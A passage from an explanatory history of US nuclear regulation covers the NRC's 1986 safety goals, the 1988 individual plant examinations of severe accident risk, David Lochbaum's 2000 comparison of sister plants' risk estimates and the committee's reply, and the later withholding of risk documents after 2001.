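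Lochbaum took this criticism too far by applying the 0.1% to all accidental deaths in the country, when the early-death objective covers only people living within a mile of a plant. He concluded that the NRC would accept about 95 deaths a year from nuclear accidents, or one accident killing 100,000 people every thousand years or so. At an annual risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per person, 95 deaths a year would require 190 million people to live within a mile of a reactor. His other complaint, that Congress had never explicitly approved the goal, is fairer, but the NRC had consulted the public and Congress had left it to the regulator to decide what adequate protection meant.

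The objectives also do not cover land contamination. A plant could meet both and still have an accident that made a large area uninhabitable, if people got out in time. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee discussed the loss of farmland and aquifers but could not justify a specific limit. After Chernobyl, the NRC staff acknowledged that contaminated land could be a major harm to society. But in 2000 they advised against a numerical goal because they thought the tools for predicting contamination far from a plant were too weak. They suggested a general statement about the environment instead.

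The Fukushima accident in 2011 reopened the question. Most of the advisory committee wanted the NRC to explore changes, possibly including a policy on property damage modelled on the safety goals. In 2013 the commissioners chose only to update their guidance on cost-benefit analysis. The NRC can therefore count the cost of damaged land in favour of a repair, but outsiders have no figure for acceptable contamination against which to judge a plant.

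### The goals in 2026

The NRC had not changed the 1986 statement by the time it published its history in August 2025. The staff came closest in January 2001, when Travers sent the commissioners a revision that would have added the working values for CDF and LERF and removed the abandoned guideline on large releases. The commissioners had approved the idea the year before, but declined to issue the revision and told the staff to return later with a more significant one. In July 2026 the agency proposed removing the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from its radiation protection rules, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). It had dropped the same phrase from the safety goals in 1983.

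Companies can now seek a licence for an advanced reactor under Part 53 of the NRC's regulations, an optional route that took effect on 29 April 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*). Applicants who use it must propose an overall measure of the plant's risk and a target for it. The NRC will accept the 1986 health objectives but does not require them.

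One commenter on the draft rule wanted the NRC to write the health objectives into it, so that efficiency would not come before health. Another wanted to delete the whole section, calling it a "back-door" way to restore objectives that the commissioners had told the staff to take out. The NRC rejected both requests. In 1990 the commissioners had told their staff to use the safety goals to define "safe enough", but the NRC now wrote that no single requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough, and it refused to equate meeting the risk target with adequate protection.

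Part 53 requires applicants to have a risk target, which the 1986 policy did not require of plant owners. But applicants can propose different measures, so an outsider may have to work out whether one company's target is stricter than another's before asking why a plant misses its target.

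## The order that every US plant examine its own accident risk

The safety goals gave the NRC a figure to compare plants with, but in the 1980s some plants still had no risk assessment. In 1985 the commissioners concluded that existing plants posed no undue risk and that there was no immediate need for new rules on severe accidents. They also knew from PRAs some owners had done that a systematic search could find weaknesses specific to one plant, which the owner could fix at low cost.

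On 23 November 1988 the NRC therefore asked every company licensed to run or build a power reactor to examine its own plant for severe accident vulnerabilities, in what it called an individual plant examination (IPE). The NRC made the request in a letter, *Individual Plant Examination for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1988), better known as Generic Letter 88-20.

Although the NRC only "requested" an examination, a company could hardly refuse. The request was made under section 50.54(f) of the NRC's regulations, which obliges a licensee to answer questions in writing and under oath so that the agency can decide whether to change, suspend or revoke the licence. The NRC expected each response to take 8,100 hours of work, or about four years of one person's time, spread over three years.

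The NRC set four purposes for the examination. Each owner was to:

- develop an appreciation of how severe accidents behave;
- understand the most likely severe accidents at its own plant;
- gain a more quantitative understanding of the probabilities of core damage and of a release of radioactivity;
- reduce those probabilities, if necessary, by changing equipment and procedures.

Only the last of these four purposes is about changing the plant. The other three are about what the owner understands, and none is about informing the public.

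### What the owners had to do

An owner could choose from three methods. It could carry out a PRA of at least Level 1 and add an analysis of how the containment would perform. It could use a method from IDCOR, an industry research programme on severe accidents, with improvements that the NRC specified. Or it could propose another systematic method for the NRC to accept. An owner with an existing PRA could submit that study if the owner certified that it reflected the current plant. The NRC did not ask for a Level 3 analysis of harm outside the plant.

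The agency wanted engineers who knew the plant's design, controls and procedures to take part in the analysis, and it wanted a separate in-house review of the result. The aim was for what they learned to become part of the plant's procedures and training, which is less likely if a consultant does the study and leaves. Each owner had to document how much its own staff had taken part.

The NRC published a draft of its detailed reporting guidance, NUREG-1335, in January 1989. It discussed the draft with the industry at a workshop and issued the final version that August with a covering letter, *Initiation of The Individual Plant Examination For Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1989). Owners then had 60 days to send in a plan, and the NRC expected results within three years.

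The NRC included with the same letter a list of improvements for owners of one type of boiling water reactor to "seriously consider". One was a backup cooling water supply with a pump that would still run if the plant lost all its alternating-current power. Otherwise, the NRC left the owners to work out what needed improving.

The NRC required plant owners to submit the core damage frequency (CDF), the event trees with their numbers, the data and their sources, the fault trees for the most important systems, a list of assumptions, and any improvements they had chosen to make. Owners also had to describe every group of accident sequences that contributed at least 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, or at least 5% of the total CDF. The NRC had owners keep the remaining fault trees, the notebooks on each system, the plant walk-through reports, and anything else an auditor would need. The submittals therefore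 contained the main results and many of the assumptions, but not the full working model.

### Earthquakes, fires and other external events

The 1988 letter covered only accidents that begin with a fault inside the plant, including a burst pipe that floods a room. In June 1991 the NRC asked for a second examination, the IPEEE, to cover earthquakes, fires, high winds, floods from outside and transport accidents. The NRC wanted owners to understand these risks but did not insist that they estimate a frequency for each.

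For earthquakes, an owner could do a PRA or use a margins method, which checks whether the equipment needed to shut the reactor down safely would survive an earthquake of a chosen strength. The NRC sorted 69 sites in the central and eastern United States into four groups by the severity of the local hazard, and asked for more analysis at the more exposed sites.

In 1994 the NRC published new estimates of earthquake hazard that were lower than its earlier ones. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, used these estimates to argue that most plants in one of the middle groups should do a smaller study, and seven owners told the NRC they intended to change their plans. The agency commissioned a review, held a public workshop and asked for comments on a draft. The NRC's *Individual Plant Examination of External Events for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1995) dropped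 some of the calculations but kept the checks on items known to be weak, such as unreinforced block walls and poorly anchored tanks, and still required a thorough walk through the plant.

Some commenters wanted the NRC to let plants do less if their estimated risk fell below a fixed cutoff. The staff refused because the estimates were so uncertain that a small shift in the cutoff would have changed whether many plants qualified.

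### Who decided what a vulnerability was

The NRC meant the examinations to find "vulnerabilities", but did not define the word in either the 1988 letter or the guidance. It warned owners that the reporting thresholds "do not represent a threshold for vulnerability", and asked each owner to explain its own criteria. Each owner also decided whether a vulnerability it found warranted correction.

The NRC compared the owners' definitions in a report usually called NUREG-1560. According to its November 1996 draft, *Individual Plant Examination Program*, about 20% of plants used guidelines from the Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC), an industry body. About 25% used the NRC's working value for CDF, often with the one-in-a-million figure for "large releases", a term the NRC never managed to define. Another 25% looked for anything that contributed disproportionately to the total,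 generally without saying how much was disproportionate. The NRC could not identify a criterion for the remaining 30%.

The choice of test made a large difference. Suppose a plant has a total CDF of 8 × 10⁻⁵, of which 5 × 10⁻⁵ comes from one group of accidents in which the plant loses all alternating-current power. These numbers are invented, but owners used all five tests below.

| Test for a vulnerability | Result for the invented plant |
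|---|---|
| One group of accidents exceeds 10⁻⁴, or half the total CDF (top level of the NUMARC guidelines) | Vulnerability, because the group makes up 63% of the total |
| One group exceeds 10⁻⁴ (the same test without the percentage) | None |
| Total CDF exceeds 10⁻⁴ | None |
| Total CDF exceeds 5 × 10⁻⁴ | None |
| One feature contributes disproportionately, compared with similar plants | None, if similar plants have the same weakness |

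Owners who dropped the percentage argued that a large share of a small total risk should not count. That argument is reasonable for a plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁶, but less so for one whose CDF is just below the NRC's working value.

The Tennessee Valley Authority used the fourth test for its Browns Ferry, Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants. Even the first, higher estimate for Watts Bar was well below the test's threshold. The owner of Turkey Point in Florida considered only the problems it was most confident about, after giving its operators all possible credit for recovery actions.

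Only about 20% of plants declared a vulnerability. One was FitzPatrick in New York, although its owner had not stated a criterion for what counted as one. The plant had four cooling loops for removing heat after a shutdown, and an earlier modification had changed which electrical supplies their parts depended on. The examination showed that if either of two safety-related supplies failed, three of the four loops would be lost. The shared electrical panel in the invented pipe-break example poses the same kind of problem. The owner was considering a cross-connection between the trains of the cooling system that serves the loops, and a new procedure for using the fire-fighting water system as a backup.

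The 20% figure is a poor guide to which plants had serious weaknesses. For example, the pumps that circulate water through a pressurised water reactor have seals that need constant cooling. If the cooling stops, the seals may leak, and at some plants the same fault also disables the pumps that would replace the lost water. The owners of Calvert Cliffs, Turkey Point, Summer and Beaver Valley called this a vulnerability. The owner of Farley in Alabama did not, though it estimated that improving seal cooling had reduced the CDF by 5 × 10⁻⁴. It may have counted the improvements before applying its test for vulnerabilities.

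### The spread of results

The NRC received 75 submittals covering 108 reactors, according to *Core damage frequency perspectives based on IPE results*, a conference paper by NRC staff and contractors. James Taylor, the agency's senior staff official, gave the commissioners an early comparison of 62 of them in *Status of IPE and IPEEE Insights Programs* (1994), before his staff had reviewed most of the figures.

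| Reactor type | Average CDF per reactor-year | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Boiling water (20 submittals) | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pressurised water (42 submittals) | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | See the three makers below |
| – Babcock & Wilcox | Below 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| – Combustion Engineering | Below 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| – Westinghouse | 10⁻⁴ | Highest 3.3 × 10⁻⁴, lowest about a hundredth of that |

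The average CDF for all 62 was 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the NRC's working value. But the figures left out earthquakes, fires and accidents during shutdown. Taylor did not name the plant with the highest CDF, though its figure matches the first estimate for Watts Bar, which has a Westinghouse reactor.

Loss of power was among the largest contributors to accident risk at many plants, because so many safety systems need electricity. In a station blackout, a plant loses both the grid and its own emergency generators. Many boiling water reactors can then cool the core with steam-driven pumps, but they need batteries to control the pumps. Taylor (1996), in *Status of the IPE and IPEEE Programs*, reported that the batteries would last two hours at Brunswick in North Carolina and 14 hours at Pilgrim in Massachusetts, where operators would switch off everything they could spare. Plants whose batteries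 lasted more than four hours had a much lower risk from blackouts.

At pressurised water reactors, leaks from the pump seals and other small losses of coolant were also important. Internal flooding mattered at several plants.

Some of the differences between plants came from their design. McGuire and Catawba have similar Westinghouse reactors, but McGuire has separate cooling systems for the pump seals and the emergency pumps, while Catawba uses one system for both. A single failure at Catawba can therefore cause a leak and prevent the operators from replacing the water. Taylor's staff estimated that this and other differences changed the risk from losing these cooling systems by a factor of about three.

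Other differences came from the analysts' choices. Zion had the lowest core damage frequency of any Westinghouse plant, partly because its owner defined core damage in an unusual way, which changed what counted as a successful response to an accident. At Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, the emergency generators looked more reliable because the owner had left out failures that could disable several of them at once. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues had found this fault, among others, in the Reactor Safety Study.

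### What changed at the plants

Nearly all the owners found something to improve, whether or not they called it a vulnerability. In the 1996 draft the NRC counted more than 500 improvements, and gave the approximate share that owners had already carried out when they submitted their examinations:

| Kind of improvement | Boiling water reactors | Pressurised water reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures and operations | 45% | 35% |
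| Design and equipment | 65% | 45% |
| Maintenance | 50% | 60% |

Maintenance changes were rare. Owners had carried out roughly 55% of the improvements at boiling water reactors and 40% at pressurised water reactors, weighting each kind of improvement by how common it was. They were still planning or evaluating the rest, and the NRC had not checked how many of those they later completed.

Plant owners took many of the measures against blackouts partly in response to a separate NRC rule on blackouts, so they would probably have taken some of them even without the examinations.

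The owner of the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey found that if ventilation failed in the rooms that house its electrical switchgear, the plant would eventually lose power and its means of removing heat. During the examination, the owner made an inexpensive change by writing a procedure for bringing in another source of ventilation. Including the procedure in the model reduced the estimated CDF by a factor of about 100. The real benefit depends on the operators noticing the problem and following the procedure in time, which is hard to estimate.

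The Surry plant in Virginia was vulnerable to flooding. Cooling water flows into its turbine building by gravity, so operators would have few ways to stop the water if a large valve, joint or pipe broke. The owner listed four such breaks as vulnerabilities. It considered more frequent inspections, valve motors that would work under water, better sump pumps, and devices to stop water flowing back through the drains. It estimated that its flooding improvements and "a more realistic evaluation" together lowered the core damage frequency by 10⁻³ per reactor-year. The NRC's draft does not separate the two effects, so some of the reduction may have come from the new evaluation and not from changes to the plant.

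At Indian Point 3, the pumps that supply backup water to the steam generators depend on ventilation. The owner proposed an even simpler fix, a written instruction to open a roll-up door if the ventilation failed, which would reduce the CDF by an estimated 6 × 10⁻⁴. The NRC listed none of the plant's improvements as carried out at the time of the submittal.

More expensive changes also had large effects. At Palo Verde in Arizona, the owner installed two gas turbine generators and made other changes to the power supplies. It estimated that these changes together cut the CDF by almost 10⁻³.

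A plant's CDF can fall by 10⁻³ only if it started at least that high. If the estimates for Palo Verde and Surry are right, both plants had been running with a CDF about ten times the NRC's working value, or at least a calculation would have put it that high. Surry's starting figure may have been too pessimistic. Palo Verde's owner had included the improvements in the examination it submitted, so the total alone did not show how high the risk had been.

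### How the NRC checked the work

Contractors did the basic review of each submittal, and a board of NRC staff and consultants with experience in probabilistic risk assessment audited their work. The reviewers asked whether the owner's method could find vulnerabilities, judging this by whether the information was complete and the results were reasonable for a plant of that design and history. They did not try to verify the owner's estimate of core damage frequency.

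By March 1996 the NRC had finished 45 of the 75 reviews and concluded that 42 of the submittals met the intent of the 1988 letter. It could not conclude this for the other three, Dresden, Quad Cities and Zion, all owned by Commonwealth Edison in Illinois. Zion already had a full risk assessment from the early 1980s, so experience with risk assessment had not guaranteed an acceptable examination. The NRC then extended its work to cover revised submittals in such cases, and it sent other owners questions before deciding on their submittals.

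The 42 accepted submittals included Watts Bar's. Acceptance meant that the owner had made a credible search. It did not settle which of the plant's two core damage frequency (CDF) estimates was right, or whether either was acceptable.

The NRC had also explained in 1988 how it would handle disagreements with owners about improvements. It would require any change needed to meet its regulations, whatever the cost, and would recommend other changes only if they passed the backfit rule's test. This gave owners some assurance that an honest examination would not lead to unlimited demands.

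By March 1996, the NRC had received about half of the second round of examinations, which covered external events, and was already changing its plans for reviewing them because of budget cuts.

Members of the public could read the submittals at the NRC's document room in Washington, and copy them for a fee, until the agency restricted access to such material. They could also read the NRC's correspondence with owners. The draft of NUREG-1560 named individual plants and set out their definitions and improvements side by side. The NRC invited comments on the draft, and the final version, dated December 1997, has appendices of public comments and updated PRA results.

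### The effect of looking and the effect of publishing

Most of the documented improvements came from requiring owners to examine their own plants. At Hope Creek, the owner had found the ventilation problem and written the new procedure before it had a submittal for outsiders to read. The same must be true of every improvement that an owner had finished by the time it submitted its examination. None of these improvements counts as an accountability gain, because no outsider had used a published result to bring it about.

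Some owners had assessed their plants' risks without being ordered to. Pilgrim's owner had already used PRA to choose improvements, including a third emergency generator, and reported no further improvements from the examination. The order made more difference at plants whose owners had never searched systematically for accident risks.

Reporting to the regulator had an effect separate from publication. The NRC's refusal to accept three submittals gave their owner a reason to revise them, and this would have worked just as well if all the documents had been confidential. The NRC's comparisons between plants didn't depend on publication either, as its staff made them using the submittals and a private database.

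The effect of publication is harder to show. Some owners may have fixed weaknesses before critics could read about them. The submittals from Hope Creek, Farley and Palo Verde are consistent with this, because all three included recent improvements in their results. But a PRA is supposed to describe the plant as it is, so an owner with no interest in public opinion would have done the same. Publication may also have discouraged candour. Owners had to report their vulnerabilities publicly but could choose how to define "vulnerability", which gave them an incentive to define it narrowly. They would have had some of that incentive even if the reports were confidential, because the NRC would still have read them.

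Most clearly, publication let outsiders examine the assumptions. They could see that the Tennessee Valley Authority's threshold was five times the NRC's working value, or that Susquehanna's analysts had left out failures shared between generators. They could also compare plants, as critics soon did. But without the model, they could not tell how much an omission like Susquehanna's mattered.

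## What critics learned by comparing plants' published results

David Lochbaum, the nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared several of the owners' examinations and published his findings on 15 August 2000.

Lochbaum checked the numbers because the NRC had begun to let owners use risk assessments to argue for fewer tests and inspections, an approach it called risk-informed regulation. In December 1999, for example, the owner of the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa won permission to test certain valves every ten years instead of every two. Lochbaum wanted the NRC to stop allowing such cuts until owners had better assessments.

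He compared the results of plants that should have been alike, and he compared owners' assumptions about their equipment and staff with NRC records of what had happened. Neither comparison required access to anyone's model.

### Three pairs of sister plants

Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas were the best test. They were the only two plants completed from a standard design that Westinghouse had meant to sell repeatedly. Reviewers who assessed Wolf Creek's examination for the NRC also called them sister plants.

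Yet the two owners disagreed about what was most likely to go wrong. Callaway's owner ranked a burst pipe that flooded Room 3101, which contains electrical equipment, as the most likely cause of core damage. Wolf Creek has a Room 3101 too, but its owner's estimate for the same accident was a tenth as high. A small break in the reactor's piping came fifth on Callaway's list and eighteenth on Wolf Creek's, where the estimate was 20 times lower. Lochbaum concluded that the studies could not be used to rank the risks within even one plant. This is a more serious criticism than a disagreement over totals, because owners and the NRC use such rankings to decide what to inspect.

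Indian Point 2 and 3 stand next to each other in New York. Unit 3's published CDF was 27.3% higher than Unit 2's. For one accident, in which reactor water escapes through a connected low-pressure system, its estimate was 89% higher. This pair proves little, because 27.3% is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. Later figures even reverse the order. Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?*, list CDFs from the plants' licence renewal papers of 1.32 × 10⁻⁵ for Unit 2 and 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ for Unit 3. (They subtracted internal flooding where they could identify it, so the old and new figures may not cover the same accidents.)

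The risk estimates for Sequoyah and Watts Bar differed about ninefold before their owner's recalculation and twofold after it. Because the plants had the same owner, different company practices could not explain the gap. But Lochbaum took Sequoyah's figure from a 1998 document and Watts Bar's from a 1994 one, so part of the gap may reflect four more years of work on the Sequoyah plant or its risk model.

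### How one design gets two numbers

In its October 2000 reply, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards said that different results for sister plants often reflect real differences between the plants. The two reactors at St. Lucie in Florida, for instance, have different fuel assemblies, and Unit 2 has many more control rods. Sister plants may also have different operating procedures, or backup systems designed by different engineering firms.

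Lochbaum had already answered this at a hearing on 5 October, where he pointed out that most sites with two similar reactors reported exactly the same core damage frequency for both (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 2000). If small differences in design matter so much, those figures should differ too. Mario Bonaca, a member of the committee, suggested that some owners had argued that their reactors were identical and submitted one study for both.

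Owners also defined core damage differently. Lochbaum noted that some went by the water level in the reactor and others by the temperature or oxidation of the metal cladding around the fuel. If the water fell below the top of the fuel for a few minutes before a pump refilled the reactor, one owner might count this as core damage and another might not.

Then there are the data and the analysts. Unit 2's owner at Indian Point used large event trees and small fault trees, while Unit 3's did the reverse. Bonaca told the hearing that two teams assessing the same plant would certainly get different results. Modest differences in judgement are enough to produce a gap like the one at Room 3101, as this invented example shows:

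| Input for a flooded electrical room (invented) | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Floods per year | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Chance that the water disables the equipment | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that operators fail to stop the leak in time | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Chance that the remaining cooling fails | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Core damage frequency from this flood | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The two results differ by a factor of ten, although no single input differs by more than a factor of 2.5. An outsider with both sets of inputs could ask each team to defend its choices.

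There is good evidence that the gap between Callaway's and Wolf Creek's results came mostly from differences in analysis. Richard Barrett, who headed the NRC branch that reviewed such assessments, told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that the two plants' newer assessments had very similar totals and leading causes because the owners had compared their work and looked for the reasons they disagreed. He acknowledged that they could have converged on a wrong answer, but thought a more accurate one was more likely. Even if they had converged on a wrong answer, comparing their work would not have removed a gap caused by differences between the plants themselves. The committee did not mention Barrett's account in its letter.

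The agreement may not have lasted. Narukawa and colleagues collected later CDFs of 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ for Wolf Creek and 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for Callaway, but the owners submitted these figures five years apart.

Those researchers, most of them from Japanese universities and research institutes, were studying a larger discrepancy of the same kind. The published core damage frequencies (CDFs) of 11 Japanese pressurised water reactors average about a tenth of those for American reactors of the same generation. Japanese analysts use lower failure rates for several important components, in some cases about ten times lower. Extra safety equipment installed after Fukushima explains only part of the gap. Narukawa and colleagues did not recalculate any CDFs, so they could not say how much each cause contributes, but they warn against reading the low figures as a direct measure of safety. They also found that American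 estimates had tended to fall since the examinations of the 1990s, while many Japanese estimates had risen since 2004. The rise suggests to them that the earlier Japanese estimates rested on weak data and assumptions.

### Predicted and actual reliability

Comparing two plants' estimates can show that the estimates are inconsistent, but not which is more accurate. So for his fourth case, Lochbaum compared an estimate with operating records.

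Boiling water reactors have a standby liquid control system, which pumps a neutron-absorbing solution into the reactor if the control rods fail to stop the chain reaction. The system has two pumps and needs only one. The owner of Susquehanna in Pennsylvania put the system's chance of failure at 1 in 16,666. Lochbaum applied this figure to all 35 American boiling water reactors. If each reactor's system were tested once a quarter, there would be 140 tests a year and a failure about every 119 years. With monthly tests, there would be a failure about every 40 years.

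A quick search of the NRC's document room found three reports of failures in 20 months. FitzPatrick and Susquehanna itself each reported that both pumps were inoperable. At Big Rock Point in Michigan, workers dismantling the plant found a severed pipe that had disabled the system for 13 to 18 years.

The comparison is rough, because Susquehanna's owner made its estimate for only one plant, and a pump that is officially inoperable might still work in an emergency. But Big Rock Point is hard to reconcile with that estimate. If one system is out of action for 13 years, a fleet would need nearly 217,000 reactor-years without another failure to bring the average down to 1 in 16,666, which would take 35 reactors about 6,200 years.

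Dana Powers, who chaired the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, called this a "non-criticism" because no analysis can reveal a fault that nobody has discovered. Lochbaum replied that analysts had databases of human errors and equipment failures, but apparently nothing similar for design faults. Lochbaum had the stronger argument, because analysts could have allowed for faults that go unnoticed for years even though nobody could have predicted the problem with that particular pipe.

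Lochbaum also brought stronger evidence to the hearing, from the NRC's own reliability studies. Every owner's estimate for the high-pressure injection systems of boiling water reactors was more optimistic than the plant's operating record. At seven of 30 plants, the error range of the estimate for another cooling system did not overlap with that of the record. But his chart for one type of pump showed some estimates that were more optimistic than the record and others that were more pessimistic. He suspected that owners and the NRC disagreed about which breakdowns counted as a failure of the whole system, but he couldn't prove it.

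Barrett doubted that the high-pressure injection chart was representative, because it showed some systems failing 30% of the time or more and he remembered figures of a few per cent. George Apostolakis, the committee's vice-chairman, noted that owners had overestimated how often some accidents begin, which would make their results too pessimistic. The committee's letter describes the estimates as sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and adds that the NRC's staff had investigated why. At the hearing, though, Bonaca had said he was most troubled by not knowing the cause of the bias. Errors in opposite directions also don't make a study reliable, because an owner could get the total risk about right and still inspect the wrong equipment.

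### The six assumptions

Lochbaum also listed six assumptions that he thought made the published figures too low, citing the NRC's own 1996 comparison of the examinations.

The first two assumptions were that plants obey all their rules and have no design mistakes. Owners were reporting more than a thousand violations a year, and the NRC had counted 3,540 design errors between 1985 and 1994, almost one a day. The committee objected that these counts did not measure danger. An NRC study had recently found that only about 8% of the design problems from 1990, and 1% of those from 1998, had any safety significance, meaning that they might change the CDF by several accidents per million reactor-years. This is a good answer for a typical plant, since the average CDF in the early examinations was 65 per million, but a change of several per million could double the lowest published figures. The committee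 also did not show that analysts had allowed for design errors. In January 1999 the NRC's research director, Ashok Thadani, had told the agency's chairman that risk assessments did not deal with them, and called this a "recognized weakness".

Lochbaum's third complaint was that analysts use constant failure rates, as if equipment never wore out. His example was an eroded pipe that burst at a plant in Virginia in 1986 and killed four workers. The committee accepted that the studies generally leave out ageing but said, without citing a study, that inspection programmes kept real failure rates in line with the assumed ones.

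Lochbaum overstated the fourth assumption, that reactor vessels can never fail. According to the committee, analysts do consider such failures, but their frequency is negligible because regulations keep it "well below" five per million reactor-years. How far below matters, because five per million would be half the total at a plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁵.

He also overstated the fifth, that workers will not make serious mistakes. Risk assessments include human error, and the committee wrote that many experts think the assessments give operators too little credit. But Lochbaum had a good example from an NRC analysis of Susquehanna's spent fuel pool. The analysts assumed that workers would act once the water reached 125°F, and kept this assumption after two engineers pointed out that the workers had no instruments to measure its temperature.

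He also cited a government laboratory's study of 20 recent events. Human performance accounted for over 90% of the events' importance on average, compared with 5–8% of the risk in the assessments. The committee did not address this study in its letter. It could have replied that events worth investigating are more likely than most to involve human error, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

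The committee mostly agreed with Lochbaum's criticism of the last assumption, that only damage to the reactor core matters. It wanted analysts to study accidents in spent fuel pools as well, and acknowledged that many assessments treated fires and shutdown accidents less thoroughly than other accidents. But it thought an assessment with these gaps could still be used for the accidents it did cover.

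### Whether bad numbers led to bad decisions

Apostolakis thought the quality of the studies mattered only if the NRC had relied on a poor one, and he asked whether Lochbaum knew of a case. According to the transcript from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, Lochbaum said he had no examples and hadn't looked for any, because he wanted to prevent future mistakes. This surprised Apostolakis, who hadn't got that impression from the report. Lochbaum later mentioned the NRC's handling of a steam generator inspection at Indian Point 2, but that didn't answer the question because, by his own account, it was one person's snap judgement.

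The committee therefore rejected his main recommendation, that the NRC should stop using risk assessments to decide what is acceptable until the faults were fixed. It complained that he had barely mentioned the other things the NRC considers, such as safety margins and layers of backup protection. It also rejected his claim that, without accurate probabilities, a regulator can manage risk properly only by requiring every possible precaution. He had said at the hearing that he wasn't advocating such a requirement. The committee wrote, "Are there deficient PRAs out there? Yes." But it doubted that the NRC would rely on them, because the staff examine an assessment more closely when more depends on it.

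Nobody at the hearing cited a bad decision caused by a bad risk assessment, which supports the committee's position. However, outsiders could hardly have found one while owners kept their newer assessments private. The NRC still used the old examinations for some purposes. Lochbaum showed the committee a January 2000 NRC worksheet for judging inspection findings at Indian Point 2, which included a human error probability from the plant's examination. Garth Parry of the NRC replied that the worksheets were only a first screening and that the staff were still collecting the numbers.

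### Standards and peer review

Lochbaum and the committee both wanted minimum standards for risk assessments. Lochbaum blamed the wide spread of results largely on the lack of such standards, and the committee expected a standard to make results depend less on who did the analysis. The committee was surprised that he had not mentioned the work on standards already under way at the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, the American Nuclear Society and the NRC, among others.

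Others had started this work before him. The NRC's 1996 draft included a chapter on the attributes of a good PRA. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Summary Report* (2000), the committee sent the NRC's chairman its own assessment of PRA quality on 7 September, four weeks before the hearing.

The industry had also begun peer reviews, in which a team of experts visited a plant, examined its risk assessment and graded the assessment from 1 to 4. Seven weeks after Lochbaum's report came out, an industry representative told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that the reviews had covered more than half of the country's plants.

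Lochbaum had received the guidelines for these reviews only days before the hearing. He thought they were thorough but too much like an inventory, like asking the captain of the Titanic whether he had lifeboats but not whether there were enough for everyone. Barrett answered that the reviewers did check for adequacy, and that the NRC had told the industry to document its detailed criteria so that outsiders could see them.

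These efforts grew into a formal system. According to Narukawa and colleagues, when American owners use risk assessments in regulatory decisions, they support them with peer review against a standard from the two engineering societies, along with the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200, now in its third revision (2020). Some of the results become public. For example, when Callaway's owner applied to change the plant's licence, it gave the NRC a table of the peer reviewers' more significant findings that were still open. An outsider can learn more from such a list than from a CDF, because it shows where other engineers thought the model was weak.

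The biggest gain from Lochbaum's report was therefore the committee's explanation. The standards and peer reviews were already on their way, and the owners of Callaway and Wolf Creek had reconciled their results before the hearing.

In 2017 Lochbaum argued that little had improved. He compared the owners' and the NRC's estimates of the added risk from ten of the most serious violations the NRC had found since 2000. The owners' estimates averaged 12.7% of the NRC's, compared with 11.8% for the ten worst events of 1969–1979. But the earlier ten include Three Mile Island, where both sides put the chance of core damage at 100% because it had happened. The other nine average only about 2%, so the gap had narrowed roughly sixfold. It was still large, with the owners' estimates averaging about an eighth of the NRC's, though Lochbaum had picked violations that the NRC rated as serious, which favours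 cases where its estimate was high.

Lochbaum had less success in asking all owners to publish their current assessments. Powers worried at the hearing that putting the assessments on the official licensing record would "ossify" them, when owners ought to keep them up to date. As a compromise, Lochbaum said he could do without full access if the NRC published its standards and its checks that owners had met them. Barrett said that, partly because of Lochbaum's report, the industry was discussing whether to release much more, but the NRC later restricted access to documents of this kind.

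## How the risk models moved out of public view

When Lochbaum could not get the owners' current risk results in 2000, the reason had nothing to do with security.

### Updates that stayed with the owners

The NRC had asked plant owners to submit the examinations only once. Owners continued to revise their PRAs as they changed equipment and collected new failure records, but no rule required them to send in each revision. They kept the working models, which NRC staff could inspect at the plant.

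The NRC also built its own models, called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models. According to the NRC's *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan*, NRC analysts use them to assess risk independently of the plant owners, including in the Accident Sequence Precursor program. When the country had 99 operating reactors, the NRC's 75 models covered all of them. The NRC had checked the models against the owners' PRAs, either at the plant or with information the owner supplied. It therefore had a fairly current view of each plant's risk, while the public still had to rely on the old examinations.

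Newer risk figures became public when a plant's owner requested something from the NRC, for example in Indian Point's licence renewal papers. Owners that made no request could keep their figures private.

### The website shutdown and the 2002 criteria

In October 2001, a month after the 11 September attacks, the NRC took its website offline. NRC's *FOIA/PA-2002-0256* (2003), an index of internal records, lists complaints made within days by Congressman Edward Markey, the campaign group Public Citizen and others. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear group, asked the agency to suspend the licence renewal case for the McGuire and Catawba plants until their safety analysis reports were public again. The NRC denied the motion on 11 December.

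In April 2002, the staff paper COMSECY-02-0015 proposed criteria for withholding documents, and the commissioners approved them in May. The staff were to withhold information only if it would give a terrorist "a clear and significant benefit", and to release it if it was unclear whether withholding it would do more good than harm. But NRC's *Criteria to Be Used When Deciding Whether to Withhold Information* listed individual plant examinations and "other risk and facility vulnerability information" as examples of material that might qualify for withholding.

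The staff read this broadly. Richards (2004), in *Guidance on the Withholding from Public Disclosure of Sensitive, Unclassified Information*, listed what they had taken it to cover:

- the examinations and later PRA updates;
- PRA models and their results;
- the notebooks that inspectors used to estimate how much a problem at a plant mattered;
- the supporting documents for licensing decisions based on risk.

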